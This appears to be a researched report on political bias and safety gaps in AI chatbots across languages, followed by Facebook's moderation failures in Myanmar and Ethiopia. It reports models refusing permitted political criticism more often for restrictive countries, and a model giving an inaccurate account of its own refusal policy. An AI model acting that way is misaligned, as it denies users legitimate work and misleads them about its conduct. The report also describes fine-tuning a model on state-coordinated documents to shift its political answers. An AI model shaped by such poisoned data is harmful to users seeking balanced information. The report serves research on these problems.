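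The Board tested the models through cloud services that businesses use to build their own products, and it switched off those services' content filters. It did not test the chat apps, although the Associated Press' *AI Chatbots at Risk of Spreading Government Restrictions on Speech* (2026) describes the results as the behaviour of chatbots. The study is therefore more controlled than ADL's, but it provides weaker evidence of what someone sees in the Claude or Gemini app.

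The requests concerned five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or don't enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). In each place, the Board chose four targets, such as a named leader or the government as a whole. For each target, it asked for a protest flyer, a satirical limerick, three yes-or-no opinions, and two texts that justified violence or used it to mock the target. It made every request five times and got answers to 13,524 of the planned 14,000 requests. A flyer that praised its target or stayed neutral counted as a refusal. Automated classifiers did most of the labelling, and their labels matched people's on 97% of a separate sample of 390 answers.

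The models refused 14% of requests for flyers and limericks about the five freer places and 34% of similar requests about the other five. The table gives the rates for eight of the ten models.

| Model | Refused: criticism allowed | Refused: criticism punished |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
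| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The Board estimates that, after allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for places where the law punishes criticism. At that ratio, a model that refused 10% of requests about freer places would refuse about 49% of requests about places with such laws. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.75 to 27.1, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

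Every request was in English, so this isn't a failure of transfer between languages. Most of these models did more or less what Thai or Saudi law would require, even though the user might be in Australia. The Board gives the example of a group in Brisbane that wants to protest against the Saudi government, which is legal in Australia.

The example doesn't quite match the test, though, because the flyer request began "There is a protest in" and then named the place the flyer was about. A model could reasonably infer that the user was in Thailand, where handing out a flyer against the king could lead to prison, so refusing may be a clumsy way of protecting the user. That explanation fits refusals to write a limerick less easily, but those refusals were generally less common. Requests that placed the protest in Brisbane would show how much of the gap comes from concern for the user.

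Refusals also did not always match local law. Taiwan protects political speech, but it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5% of requests about Taiwan, compared with 47.5% for the other four places in its group. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 47.5% and 7.5%. Turkey punishes criticism, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick produced all five flyers against President Erdoğan. Some models may be reacting to how sensitive a subject seems in their training text, which often, but not always, corresponds to restrictive laws.

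The models' explanations are of little help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to make four of five flyers against Erdoğan, and one of its answers included the claim that it made no such material about any political figure, "regardless of country". But it made all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's lèse-majesté laws, which forbid insulting the monarchy. These counts are small. A model with a 55% refusal rate would refuse all five requests about one time in twenty.

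Nicolas Suzor, the Board member who helped to lead the research, says in *An Export We Don't Want* that inadequate checks by the companies could explain many of the effects, without any deliberate censorship. A single company policy is unlikely to be the whole cause, because Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash come from the same company, yet one refused 30% of the requests about restrictive places and the other refused none. In China, however, regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content, according to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. DeepSeek-V3 gave an opinion favourable to the Chinese authorities in all 60 answers that the Board could count.

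Across all ten models, 41% of responses about each group of places were refusals to give an opinion. When the models did answer, they were more likely to recommend supporting the freer governments, but also more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones. Of the 232 answers that said this about restrictive governments, 133 mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 18 of the 145 about freer ones. This fits concern for the user's safety better than sympathy for the government.

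### State-controlled media in training text

The Associated Press reported the Board's results together with a university study of how governments can influence a model through its training text. A state that controls its newspapers also controls much of what people can read and copy in the national language. The study, *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026), traced this influence in China and then looked for the same pattern elsewhere.

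In CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models, about 3.1 million of the Chinese documents (1.64%) matched material that the Chinese state had scripted or coordinated. That was roughly 41 times the number that matched Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. The training data of commercial models evidently included such material too. Given the first half of a distinctive state-media phrase, the models completed it correctly 3–10% of the time, at least as often as they completed ordinary web phrases.

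To test whether state-coordinated documents change a model's answers, the researchers gave an open model, Llama 2 13B, extra training on them. With only 6,400 documents, its answers to questions in Chinese about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the team reports that when asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the model answered yes before the extra training but afterwards called China a democratic country. The researchers warn that documents added last influence models more, so the same text mixed into a full training set would probably have a smaller effect.

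Commercial models show the difference expected from this experiment. Nine people compared Chinese and English answers to the same questions about China without knowing which was which, and rated the Chinese answer more favourable to the government in 75.3% of comparisons. In 37 countries where one language dominates, models also gave answers more favourable to those in power when asked in the local language. This effect appeared mainly where the press was less free, and was small where it was freest.

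The researchers note that this last result is a correlation. Countries with little press freedom may also have less online text overall, or text that differs in other ways. The Chinese experiment makes media control a credible cause, but it doesn't measure how much of the effect media control explains in other countries, such as Turkmenistan. The models in the *Nature* paper are no longer in use, but the team repeated its analyses on newer ones, including GPT-5.5, and reports that the findings held. It found no evidence that governments had set out to influence the models.

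The university study doesn't readily explain the Board's results. Waight and colleagues measured how favourable the answers were, mostly outside English, while the Board counted refusals in English. Training on state media should also make a model more favourable to the government that controls those media, yet the Board's models were more willing to recommend supporting the freer governments. The study may better explain ADL's results. Iran also controls its press, and a model trained on that press would probably give softer answers about the Iranian government in Persian, as Gemini did. Less Persian text, fewer searches or a softened translation could also produce such answers.

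Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a machine-learning specialist who wasn't involved in either study, told the Associated Press that developers could avoid counting thousands of copies of one state narrative as thousands of independent voices. That would give repeated text less weight, but it couldn't supply criticism that censors had blocked from publication.

### What developers publish by language

Developers can test a model in many languages before release, and they publish some of the results in system cards or model cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. These results could be the best sign of whether the safety gap between languages is closing in the leading models, though the companies are evaluating their own models.

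Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, from the first half of 2026, covers Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. *Section 8*, an online summary of the card, reports "minimal differences" between these languages. Overall, the model gave a harmless response to 97.84% of requests that broke the rules and declined 0.06% of harmless requests. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 99.27% and 0.71%.

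This is reasonable evidence that Anthropic's models have little or no gap on direct requests in those seven languages. All seven have plenty of text online, so the result can't be extended to Yoruba or Amharic. Akinode and colleagues found a large gap in African languages for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Persian isn't on Anthropic's list either. Opus 4.6 is the Claude model that ADL tested. Its high score doesn't contradict ADL's criticism, because a model can decline nearly every request for something forbidden and still give a vague or outdated answer to a loaded question about a war.

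Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* model card, from February 2026, reports a change of 0.11 percentage points in "Multilingual Safety" from Gemini 3 Pro. This figure is harder to use because it doesn't show how safe either model was or how the languages differ.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, claims that the model handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. An overall improvement can leave the gap in safety behaviour between English and Igbo unchanged, or even widen it.

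These statements don't show whether the gap is closing in low-resource languages. Readers can check the full cards for newer models, such as Anthropic's cards for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). To show whether the gap is closing, a card would have to give rates by language for the old and new models on the same requests.

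## The moderation record in Myanmar

Facebook's record in Myanmar predates chatbot audits and is far more serious than anything they have found. After 2012, Facebook became the main source of information for many people there, while the company employed almost nobody who could read Burmese. Hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, spread on the site before and during the army's attacks on them in 2017.

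Most of the evidence comes from four investigations, none of which had full access to Facebook's data. The United Nations' Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar (2018) investigated human rights violations, mainly by the security forces. Reuters journalists interviewed former content reviewers for *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018) and worked with a human rights centre at the University of California, Berkeley, to collect more than 1,000 hateful posts.

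Facebook paid for the third, BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018). BSR, which advises companies on human rights, kept editorial control, but Facebook commented on the work before the final version. BSR consulted about 60 people, relied partly on information from Facebook and did not audit how well the company's policies worked. The fourth is *The Social Atrocity* (2022) by Amnesty International, which is funded mainly by members and individual donors. The report draws on internal documents leaked by the whistle-blower Frances Haugen and argues for compensation for the Rohingya.

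### From the first warnings to the admission

In 2012 only 1.1% of Myanmar's population used the internet. The government opened the phone market to competition the next year, and the price of a SIM card fell from more than $200 to as little as $2. Phone companies let customers use Facebook without paying for data. By mid-2018 Facebook had around 20 million users in Myanmar, about the same as the number of internet users. According to BSR, shops sold phones with Facebook already installed, and many new users didn't know how to use a browser or judge whether a story was true.

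Facebook received early warnings about hate speech in Myanmar. In November 2013 Aela Callan, a documentary filmmaker studying hate speech there, met a vice-president at the company's headquarters in California. During 2014 Matt Schissler, a researcher, and other activists sent the company examples, including a page whose title threatened genocide against all Muslims. Facebook removed that page. In July 2014 false rumours of a rape by Muslims set off riots in Mandalay, in which a Buddhist man and a Muslim man died, and the government briefly blocked Facebook. Schissler and David Madden, a technology entrepreneur, each gave a talk on the danger at Facebook's headquarters in 2015.

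In August 2017 Myanmar's security forces began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya in northern Rakhine State. They killed thousands of people and drove more than 700,000 into Bangladesh, over 80% of the Rohingya living in the area. The government denied the accusations. On 1 September the head of the army, Min Aung Hlaing, declared on his Facebook page that the country had no Rohingya race.

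In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg said in an interview that Facebook's systems had detected and removed incendiary messages the previous September. Six Myanmar organisations that had been reporting such messages replied, "We believe your system, in this case, was us." Zuckerberg apologised. The UN mission later called the role of social media in the atrocities "significant". Amnesty International recounts that the mission had repeatedly reported a post whose commenters called for a man's death, and that it described Facebook's response as "slow and ineffective".

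When Facebook published BSR's assessment in November 2018, it admitted that before that year "we weren't doing enough" to stop people using the site to incite violence (Warofka, 2018, *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar*).

### Who could read the posts

Reuters based its early figures for Burmese-speaking reviewers largely on messages that Facebook employees had sent to activists in a private group. The later figures came from people familiar with the work and from Facebook itself.

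| Date | Burmese-speaking reviewers | Facebook users in Myanmar |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1 | not given |
| Early 2015 | 2 | not given |
| Later in 2015 | about 4 | 7.3 million |
| During the 2017 violence | not disclosed | not given |
| Mid-2018 | about 60 | 18–20 million |
| November 2018 | 99 | 18–20 million |

There was about one reviewer for every 1.8 million users in 2015 and about one for every 300,000 in mid-2018. The most important figure, the number of Burmese-speaking reviewers during the atrocities, is missing. Amnesty wrote in 2022 that Facebook had never disclosed it. The final count comes from a company spokesperson quoted in Frontier Myanmar's *On social media, cleaning up isn't easy*.

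Facebook had outsourced much of its review of Burmese posts to Accenture, a consulting firm, whose team in Manila at first had no Burmese speakers. One former worker told Reuters that when possible hate speech was in a language the team couldn't read, they said so and left the problem to Facebook.

Even reviewers who knew Burmese had little time for each post. Former reviewers described making at least 1,000 decisions a day, some in a few seconds, and said the company had trained them to leave a post up when in doubt. Facebook replied that it set no quota. Reviewers worked through a queue of posts, most of them reported by users, and did not search for hate speech, so a post that nobody reported could stay up no matter how many reviewers spoke Burmese.

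A reviewer who knew Burmese could still be prejudiced against minorities. People in Myanmar told BSR that such prejudice was common among teachers, politicians and religious leaders. BSR therefore recommended hiring reviewers from different ethnic groups and checking their decisions for bias. It also heard calls for more material in minority languages such as Shan, Karen and Mon. Facebook told Frontier Myanmar that it could review content in other "dialects" spoken in the country, but did not say how many people did so.

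### Reporting a post in English

Facebook users in Myanmar could write posts in Burmese before they could report posts in Burmese. The site's menus, including those for reporting, were at first only in English, which most people in the country don't speak. Facebook later added a Burmese version with the help of volunteer translators.

Reporting was difficult even for activists who knew English and had contacts inside Facebook. One of them reported a photograph of an aid worker in a post that called him a traitor to the nation and had been shared 229 times. Facebook answered that the photograph didn't break its rules. After six weeks of complaints, an employee explained that the reviewers had ignored the words above the picture because the activist had reported only the picture. An English speaker could also have run into this fault in the design of the reporting system, but a Burmese speaker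 using English menus would have had even less chance of discovering what had gone wrong.

After the Mandalay riots, the government began emailing cases to Facebook. Chris Tun, a consultant who helped set this up, told Reuters that the government first had to translate the Burmese posts into English. By late 2018, Facebook was publishing its rules as cartoons for people who couldn't read, according to Devex's *Why Facebook needs more than technical fixes in Myanmar and beyond*. BSR still recommended that Facebook make major announcements in Burmese as well as English.

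### Two ways of storing the same word

Burmese text was also difficult for software to process. Computers store text as numbers, and Unicode is the international standard for which letter or sign each number represents. Most phones in Myanmar, over 90% according to BSR, instead used Zawgyi, a non-standard system that gives some of the same numbers different meanings and can store the parts of a syllable in a different order.

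Two phones that use different systems for storing text might store the same word as 12, 40, 7 and 40, 15, 7. A reader whose phone uses the same system as the writer's sees the right word. But a filter that searches for the first series will miss the second, and a program trained on text in one system will misinterpret some of the text in the other. Converting everything to one system before searching solves this only if the software first identifies which system the writer used.

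A Facebook official acknowledged to Reuters that this kind of problem made it hard for the company's systems to identify slurs and other hate speech in Burmese. People with Zawgyi phones also couldn't properly read instructions written in Unicode. BSR advised Facebook to stop offering Zawgyi to new users and to improve its converters. BSR also reported that the company had recently "disabled Unicode for new users", but it almost certainly meant Zawgyi.

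Reuters found a Burmese post from August 2017 that used a slur for Muslims and called on people to kill all those they saw in Myanmar. Facebook's machine translation into English was "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar." An English-speaking employee could have learned little about the post from this translation. Facebook said it used a different system to detect hate speech, so the error doesn't prove that its filter misread the post in the same way.

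### The word "kalar"

The slur in that post was "kalar", which many people in Myanmar use as an insult for the Rohingya, other Muslims and people of South Asian origin. The same syllables appear in ordinary Burmese words, including the name of a common split pea.

In 2017 Facebook began removing posts that contained the word. Its stated policy was to remove only posts that used the word to attack people, but it also removed harmless posts, including some that discussed or criticised the slur. The company acknowledged at the time that it had struggled to tell these uses apart.

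Meanwhile, hateful uses stayed up. One of the posts that Reuters found in August 2018 called the Rohingya "non-human kalar dogs" and urged people to destroy their race. It dated from September 2017, after the removals had begun. Facebook removed the examples that Reuters sent it and agreed that all of them broke its rules. Other posts contained no slur to search for. One commenter responded to a picture of Rohingya refugees in a boat by urging people to set fire to them.

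The Reuters collection is evidence that hateful posts stayed online, but it can't show what share of them did, because the journalists were looking for posts that were still up. No one has published a count of the harmless posts that Facebook removed. We know that the company made both kinds of error with this word, but not how often it made each.

### Were the rules themselves at fault?

Most of the people BSR consulted thought Facebook's rules were broadly right but poorly enforced. Many of the posts in the Reuters collection plainly broke Facebook's existing rule against dehumanising speech about ethnic groups, so the company didn't need a new rule for Myanmar to remove them.

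Facebook's rules on false stories also suited Myanmar poorly. Until July 2018, Facebook generally made such stories less prominent instead of removing them. A false accusation of rape can start a riot without insulting anyone's religion or calling for violence, so even a reviewer with perfect Burmese might have left it up. That July, Facebook changed its worldwide policy to allow the removal of misleading posts intended to contribute to violence.

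Facebook also defined a terrorist organisation as a non-governmental group that uses planned violence for certain ends. This definition could cover Myanmar's ethnic armed groups, including those the state recognised, but not the national army. BSR warned that Facebook might remove legitimate dissent or evidence of abuses as a result, and recommended a narrower definition.

### Ranking, the army and money

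Amnesty puts less weight on language than on how Facebook chooses which posts people see. The company earns money from advertising, so its software favours posts that keep people on the site, and these are often provocative. If Amnesty is right, additional Burmese-speaking reviewers would have been removing posts that Facebook's software was helping to spread.

After the Mandalay riots, Facebook supported a campaign against hate speech in Myanmar by releasing stickers that people could put on hateful posts to object to them. An activist involved told Amnesty that the ranking software counted each sticker as a sign that people enjoyed the post, and showed the post to more people.

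The leaked documents quoted in Amnesty's summary are more general. In 2016 Facebook's researchers wrote that "our recommendation systems grow the problem" of extremism, and according to a 2019 document, the features that spread posts were a significant reason why hate speech flourished. These documents are good evidence that the company knew of the risk, but they don't measure how much ranking contributed to the spread of anti-Rohingya posts in Myanmar.

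The army was also using Facebook deliberately. In August 2018 the company removed 52 pages and 18 accounts, some of which had posed as independent sources of news and opinion while spreading the army's messages. The UN's Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar later examined 43 pages and 10,000 posts from the second half of 2017. It concluded in 2024 that coordinated hate campaigns had formed part of a broader strategy to dehumanise the Rohingya. A reviewer who saw one post at a time would have struggled to spot such a campaign in any language, because finding it requires tracing who controls the pages.

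Commercial priorities help explain the language failures as well as the ranking. Facebook reported a profit of $15.9 billion in 2017, so it could have afforded to hire more than a handful of Burmese speakers in the years before. The phone companies are partly responsible for the site's rapid spread, since Telenor, one of the largest, says offering it free was entirely its own idea. But Facebook knew by 2015 that it had millions of users in Myanmar and about four people to read their posts.

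Facebook had no staff in Myanmar, which activists saw as a sign of neglect. BSR agreed that local staff would help, but pointed out that the government could have threatened them or used them to demand content removals. BSR doubted that Facebook could have banned the generals in 2018 if it had employed people there.

The language failures best explain why open calls for violence stayed up after people reported them. They explain much less about why those posts reached so many people, and they don't explain why the army wrote some of them.

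### How far posts caused violence

Nobody has shown how many of the killings would have happened without Facebook. BSR wrote that the relationship between posts and violence was "not fully understood", and the UN mission called for an independent and thorough study of it. Such a study would need Facebook's records of who saw which posts, where and when.

Serious violence against the Rohingya occurred before most people in Myanmar were online. In 2012, when hardly anyone there used the internet, clashes in Rakhine State killed scores of people and displaced 140,000, most of them Muslims. The army carried out the 2017 attacks, and it had its own chain of command and didn't need Facebook to give orders. Posts may still have made the attacks easier by persuading the public to support them or encouraging civilians to join in. The connection is closer in Mandalay, where the riots followed directly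 from the rumours, though these also circulated outside Facebook.

BSR and Amnesty disagree about Facebook's responsibility, although both apply the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under these principles, a company that contributes to a harm should help to put it right, while one only linked to it through its products should act to reduce the risk but has no duty to put the harm right. BSR put Facebook in the second group because users, not the company, wrote the posts. Amnesty concluded that the company, now called Meta, "substantially contributed" to the harm because its software promoted the posts.

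BSR's classification suited the client that paid for it, and Amnesty's supports its own campaign for compensation. The evidence about ranking gives Amnesty the better argument, because the company itself decides which posts to promote. BSR also wrote three years before the leak. Neither classification estimates how much violence the posts caused.

### What Facebook changed

Facebook told Reuters in 2018 that it had been "too slow to respond" to concerns from Myanmar. It said its remedy combined people, technology, policies and local programmes. It hired reviewers, changed its rule on misleading posts and, in August 2018, banned 20 people and organisations, including the army's television network and Min Aung Hlaing, who seized power in a coup in 2021.

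Facebook (2018) also reported that its software was getting better at finding hate speech in Burmese. In the last quarter of 2017, the company found 13% of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar before anyone reported it. That share rose to 52% in the second quarter of 2018 and 63% in the third, when the company took action on about 64,000 pieces of content.

These percentages are easy to misread because they leave out hate speech that Facebook never removed. If a site has 1,000 hateful posts, removes 100 and finds 63 of those itself, its figure is 63%, even though 900 posts are still up. An internal Facebook document from July 2019, quoted by Amnesty, estimated that the company acted on about 2% of the hate speech on Facebook. That estimate isn't specific to Myanmar, but it shows how different the share of hate speech acted on can be from the share of removed posts that the company found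 itself.

Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) criticised Facebook for not giving the UN mission the country-level hate speech data it had requested. Facebook did agree with BSR that it should publish more data about Myanmar, and said it was preserving the content of removed pages for international investigators.

### Claims for compensation

In December 2021, lawyers for Rohingya refugees filed civil claims against Meta in the United States and the United Kingdom. Refugees in Bangladesh had separately asked the company to pay for a $1 million education project in their camps. When Amnesty International published its report in September 2022, Meta faced at least three active cases. Refugees could also file complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, and Amnesty cites one brought with the support of Victim Advocates International. Meta told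 Amnesty that it had invested significantly in Myanmar since 2017 but couldn't discuss earlier years because of the litigation.

A separate case at the International Court of Justice concerns Myanmar's own responsibility. The Gambia accused the country of genocide in 2019. The court ruled in July 2022 that it could hear the case, which was still going on in 2026. The Gambia has also criticised Facebook's handling of records relating to the genocide claim, which Amnesty International describes as an accusation of withholding evidence.

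### Facebook in Myanmar in 2026

The most recent test is Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026), supported by the Pulitzer Center, which funds journalism. Between August 2025 and July 2026, the organisation found 232 public Facebook posts that it judged serious enough to restrict under international law. More than half targeted the Rohingya. The organisation monitored each post for a month, reported those that remained and appealed when Facebook rejected a report.

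| Stage | Posts removed | Posts still up |
|---|---|---|
| After a month, before any report by the organisation | 132 | 100 |
| After its reports | 3 | 97 |
| After its appeals | 13 | 84 |

Facebook accepted three of the 100 reports, rejected 89, and never answered the other eight. Many rejections arrived exactly 96 or 120 hours after the report. Human Rights Myanmar suspects that Facebook's system may close some reports automatically when they reach a deadline, but it can't rule out other explanations, such as batch processing.

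The result for unreported posts is more encouraging, though some of the 132 may have disappeared because users deleted their own posts. The sample leaves out posts that Facebook removed before anyone at the organisation saw them, so the company's software may do better than the table suggests. It also leaves out the most dangerous posts, because the organisation reported those at once. Only 1% of the posts in the sample incited immediate physical harm, while 75% contained slurs or mocked people's identity and 61% treated a whole group as criminals. Human Rights Myanmar made these judgements itself. It doesn't reproduce the posts because it wants to avoid spreading them, so outsiders can't check how many of Facebook's rejections were wrong.

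The test coincided with a worldwide change in Facebook's policy. In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would use its automated systems mainly against illegal content and the most severe violations, to reduce mistaken removals. Facebook's removals for hateful conduct fell from 12.2 million in the second half of 2024 to 2.5 million in the second half of 2025. Human Rights Myanmar doesn't claim that the change caused its results, and nobody can tell whether it did without earlier figures from the same test. Facebook still doesn't publish enforcement figures by country.

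## The moderation record in Ethiopia

Two years after Facebook admitted that it had done too little in Myanmar, a war began in northern Ethiopia. From November 2020 to November 2022, the Ethiopian army and its allies, including Eritrean troops and forces from the Amhara region, fought the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), the party that governed the Tigray region. *Effective Moderation of Social Media to Curb Genocidal Content*, a summary by the research institute DAIR of its work on the war, cites an estimate of 600,000 to 800,000 deaths.

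Ethiopia has about 128 million people and an estimated 100 languages. Amharic is the most widely used, Tigrinya is the main language of Tigray, and Oromo and Somali also have millions of speakers.

Many Ethiopians relied on Facebook for news of the war. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) quotes a December 2021 Oversight Board decision that drew on expert briefings. According to the briefings, Ethiopian media hardly covered the areas affected by the conflict, and people used Facebook to share information about it. Leaving up a call for violence could therefore endanger people, while removing too much could hide reports of an attack that no newspaper had covered.

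### Early warnings and a high risk rating

As in Myanmar, social media companies were warned early. Nearly a year before the war, David Kaye, then the UN's expert on freedom of expression, urged them to stay in regular contact with Ethiopian civil society groups and give them a fast way to report dangerous posts. In 2020 the killing of Hachalu Hundessa, a singer who had called for better treatment of the Oromo people, set off riots in which at least 150 people died. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, links the riots to incitement that spread almost immediately on Facebook. Facebook translated its rules into Amharic and Oromo only after the riots.

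Drawing on documents that Frances Haugen leaked in 2021, Mackintosh reports for CNN in *Facebook knew it was being used to incite violence in Ethiopia* that Facebook ranked Ethiopia in its highest priority tier for countries at risk of conflict, and that employees repeatedly warned that the company was failing to curb posts inciting violence. Platformer's *The tier list* includes Ethiopia among the countries that Facebook placed at highest risk in 2020, while the Council on Foreign Relations dates the "at risk" label to 2021, after the war had begun. Facebook may have kept more than one list, but much of the war came after both dates.

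These news organisations worked from the same leaked files, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The files are also a selection made by someone who wanted to expose the company. But employees wrote them for colleagues, not for the public, so they are strong evidence of what staff knew.

### Which languages Facebook could moderate

In 2020 Facebook had no classifiers (automatic content filters) to detect hate speech in Amharic or Oromo, according to Reuters' *Facebook knew about, failed to police, abusive content globally*. Platformer reports that the company also had no misinformation classifiers for Ethiopia. Hate speech classifiers would not have filled this gap, because a false claim that someone works for the enemy can endanger them without containing a slur or a threat. Facebook acknowledged internally in 2020 that it couldn't moderate Amharic adequately, according to Rest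 of World.

Later sources give different figures for how many Ethiopian languages Facebook's moderation covered. allAfrica's *Ethiopia* cites leaked documents showing that Facebook's "integrity systems", its tools for dealing with harmful content, supported only two. Meta's *An Update on Our Longstanding Work to Protect People in Ethiopia* (November 2021) claims that the company could review posts in four. The figures probably count different things, since Meta said it had software to detect hate speech in only two of those four languages.

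| Language | Hate-speech classifier in 2020 | Review of posts, November 2021 | Software to detect hate speech before a report, November 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | No | Yes | Yes |
| Oromo | No | Yes | Yes |
| Somali | not reported | Yes | not claimed |
| Tigrinya | not reported | Yes | not claimed |

A year into the war, Meta therefore did not claim that its software could detect hate speech in Tigrinya, the main language of Tigray. Better Tigrinya tools would have solved only part of the problem, because people who wanted to turn other Ethiopians against Tigrayans had good reason to write in Amharic. Reuters journalists reporting on the leak in 2021 found Amharic posts that called ethnic groups the enemy and threatened them with death.

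The number of languages covered is a poor measure of moderation capacity, since a single Tigrinya reviewer would be enough to count Tigrinya as covered. Meta also said it had acted on more than 92,000 pieces of content in Ethiopia on Facebook and Instagram between May and October 2021, or about 500 a day. Without an estimate of how much rule-breaking content remained, nobody can tell whether that was most of the problem or a small part.

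A failure in one language may barely change the company's worldwide figures. In 2021 Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice-president, credited AI with helping to remove 97% of hate speech proactively, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Overselling AI*. If he was using the same measure as in Myanmar, this is the share of removed posts that the company itself found. On that measure, the worldwide figure could be 97% even if Amharic posts made up 1% of removals and the company itself had found none of them, provided it had found 98% of the rest.

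### Why the repairs in Myanmar did not help

Much of what Facebook did in Myanmar couldn't be reused in Ethiopia. A reviewer hired to read Burmese can't read Amharic, and software trained on Burmese slurs won't recognise Ethiopian ones. The company could have reused its procedures for hiring reviewers and translating its rules, but in Ethiopia it again did much of this work after violence had begun.

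According to TechCentral, a Facebook employee found "significant gaps" in a 2020 internal review of how the company identified abuse in countries at risk of violence, especially Ethiopia and Myanmar. Facebook had already tried to fix its moderation in Myanmar.

Facebook sorted countries into tiers and gave some much more protection than others. Platformer reports that in the less protected countries, Facebook might have no classifiers or fact-checking partners and never opened the "war rooms" it used to monitor crises elsewhere. Platformer accepts that companies normally spend more in some markets than in others, but finds this worrying where Facebook effectively replaces the internet. Ethiopia had a high risk rating, but JURIST's *African newspaper 'The Continent' reports Facebook failed to contain hate speech* (2021) lists it among the countries with the weakest protection. These accounts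 compare tools and languages, so they don't show how much Facebook spent on moderating Amharic or Tigrinya compared with English.

Facebook answered the leak by pointing to two years of investment in Ethiopia. A spokesperson quoted by Media Matters, a campaign group critical of Facebook, said the company had added staff with local expertise and expanded its review capacity to include Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya. The reply is compatible with the leaked documents, since a company can improve its moderation considerably and still have too little when a war begins.

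### Fourteen hateful advertisements

In 2022, after Meta had said that its software could identify hate speech in Amharic, the campaign group Global Witness and the legal non-profit Foxglove tested Facebook's systems. They submitted 12 text advertisements calling for the murder of people from Ethiopia's three main ethnic groups, the Amhara, the Oromo and the Tigrayans. Facebook's systems approved all 12, according to PBS. The testers never published the advertisements.

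Meta told Global Witness that it shouldn't have approved the advertisements. About a week later, the group submitted two more in Amharic, and Facebook approved those too, according to the NZ Herald. Meta again accepted its mistake. It said it had invested heavily in safety in Ethiopia, including its ability to catch hateful content in Amharic, but that both machines and people make errors.

The approval of all 14 advertisements is unlikely to be bad luck. If the system caught half of such advertisements, all 14 would get through in only about one in 16,000 tests. If it caught one in five, that would happen in about one in 23 tests, so the result doesn't prove that the system caught nothing. Global Witness and Foxglove wanted to expose a failure, and Foxglove also supports a lawsuit against Meta over Ethiopia. But Meta agreed that the advertisements broke its rules, so the result doesn't depend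 on the testers' judgement of what is hateful.

The cause is less clear, because the Ethiopian test had no matching advertisements in English and so can't show whether the system was weak in Amharic or weak in general. Advertisements may also go through different checks from ordinary posts. Global Witness argues that Burmese and Amharic should be among the languages Facebook handles best, because mistakes in them can lead to deaths. By that reasoning, less widely used Ethiopian languages may have even less protection.

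### When staff already understood the threat

Some of the leaked evidence has little to do with missing language skills. According to JURIST's account of reporting by the newspaper The Continent, Facebook employees had identified a network of accounts, and the central accounts within it, aligned with Fano, a paramilitary group responsible for several atrocities in the Amhara region. The network was coordinating calls for violence, recruiting, raising money and publishing people's personal details to expose them to attack. Staff already understood what the network was doing and worried that it would lead to violence, so if the accounts stayed up, more Amharic speakers would not have solved the problem.

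Gathimba offers a commercial explanation. She writes that Facebook preferred "soft actions", which stop short of removing hateful posts, because removals could lower its scores for "meaningful social interactions", a measure of how much people engage with the site. She cites a leaked document, but her article is an opinion piece against the company. She also reports complaints from Ethiopian organisations in Meta's trusted partner programme, which lets local groups report dangerous content to the company. One partner recalled Facebook staff replying that they were not "arbiters of truth". A shortage of translators doesn't explain that reply, because the partner had already told the company what the problem was.

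Amnesty International's *A Death Sentence For My Father*, published in 2023, makes much the same case as its earlier report on Myanmar. It concludes that Facebook's business model had devastating effects in the Ethiopian war and that Meta contributed to serious abuses against Tigrayans. Ethiopian civil society groups and human rights experts had repeatedly warned the company, according to Addis Standard.

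Arab48's *كيف تفتح تسوية "ميتا" أبواب ضغوط قانونية أوسع عالميًا؟* (2026) reports that Meta has rejected accusations that it puts profit before safety and says it employs teams with local expertise to find content that breaks its rules in Ethiopia. Amnesty also has a stake in the dispute, because it has joined the Kenyan lawsuit against Meta as an interested party and one of the plaintiffs is its legal adviser. This doesn't refute Amnesty's findings, but only Meta has the records needed to show how often its software recommended the posts in question.

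### Fluent readers who disagree

A reviewer can understand every word of a post and still misjudge it. *Silenced voices* (2024), a study of women and social media during the war, lists labels that users applied to warring groups, ethnic groups and political parties, including "junta", "conqueror", "fascist" and "day hyena". Translating "junta" doesn't show whether the writer means a party's leaders, its soldiers or everyone from the same ethnic group.

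Suppose a post welcomes the news that "the junta has left our town". One reviewer may read it as relief that soldiers have gone, and another as celebration that Tigrayan families have been driven out. To choose between these readings, they would need to know what had just happened in the town and how people there used "junta". Both reviewers might speak perfect Amharic, so better language training wouldn't settle the disagreement.

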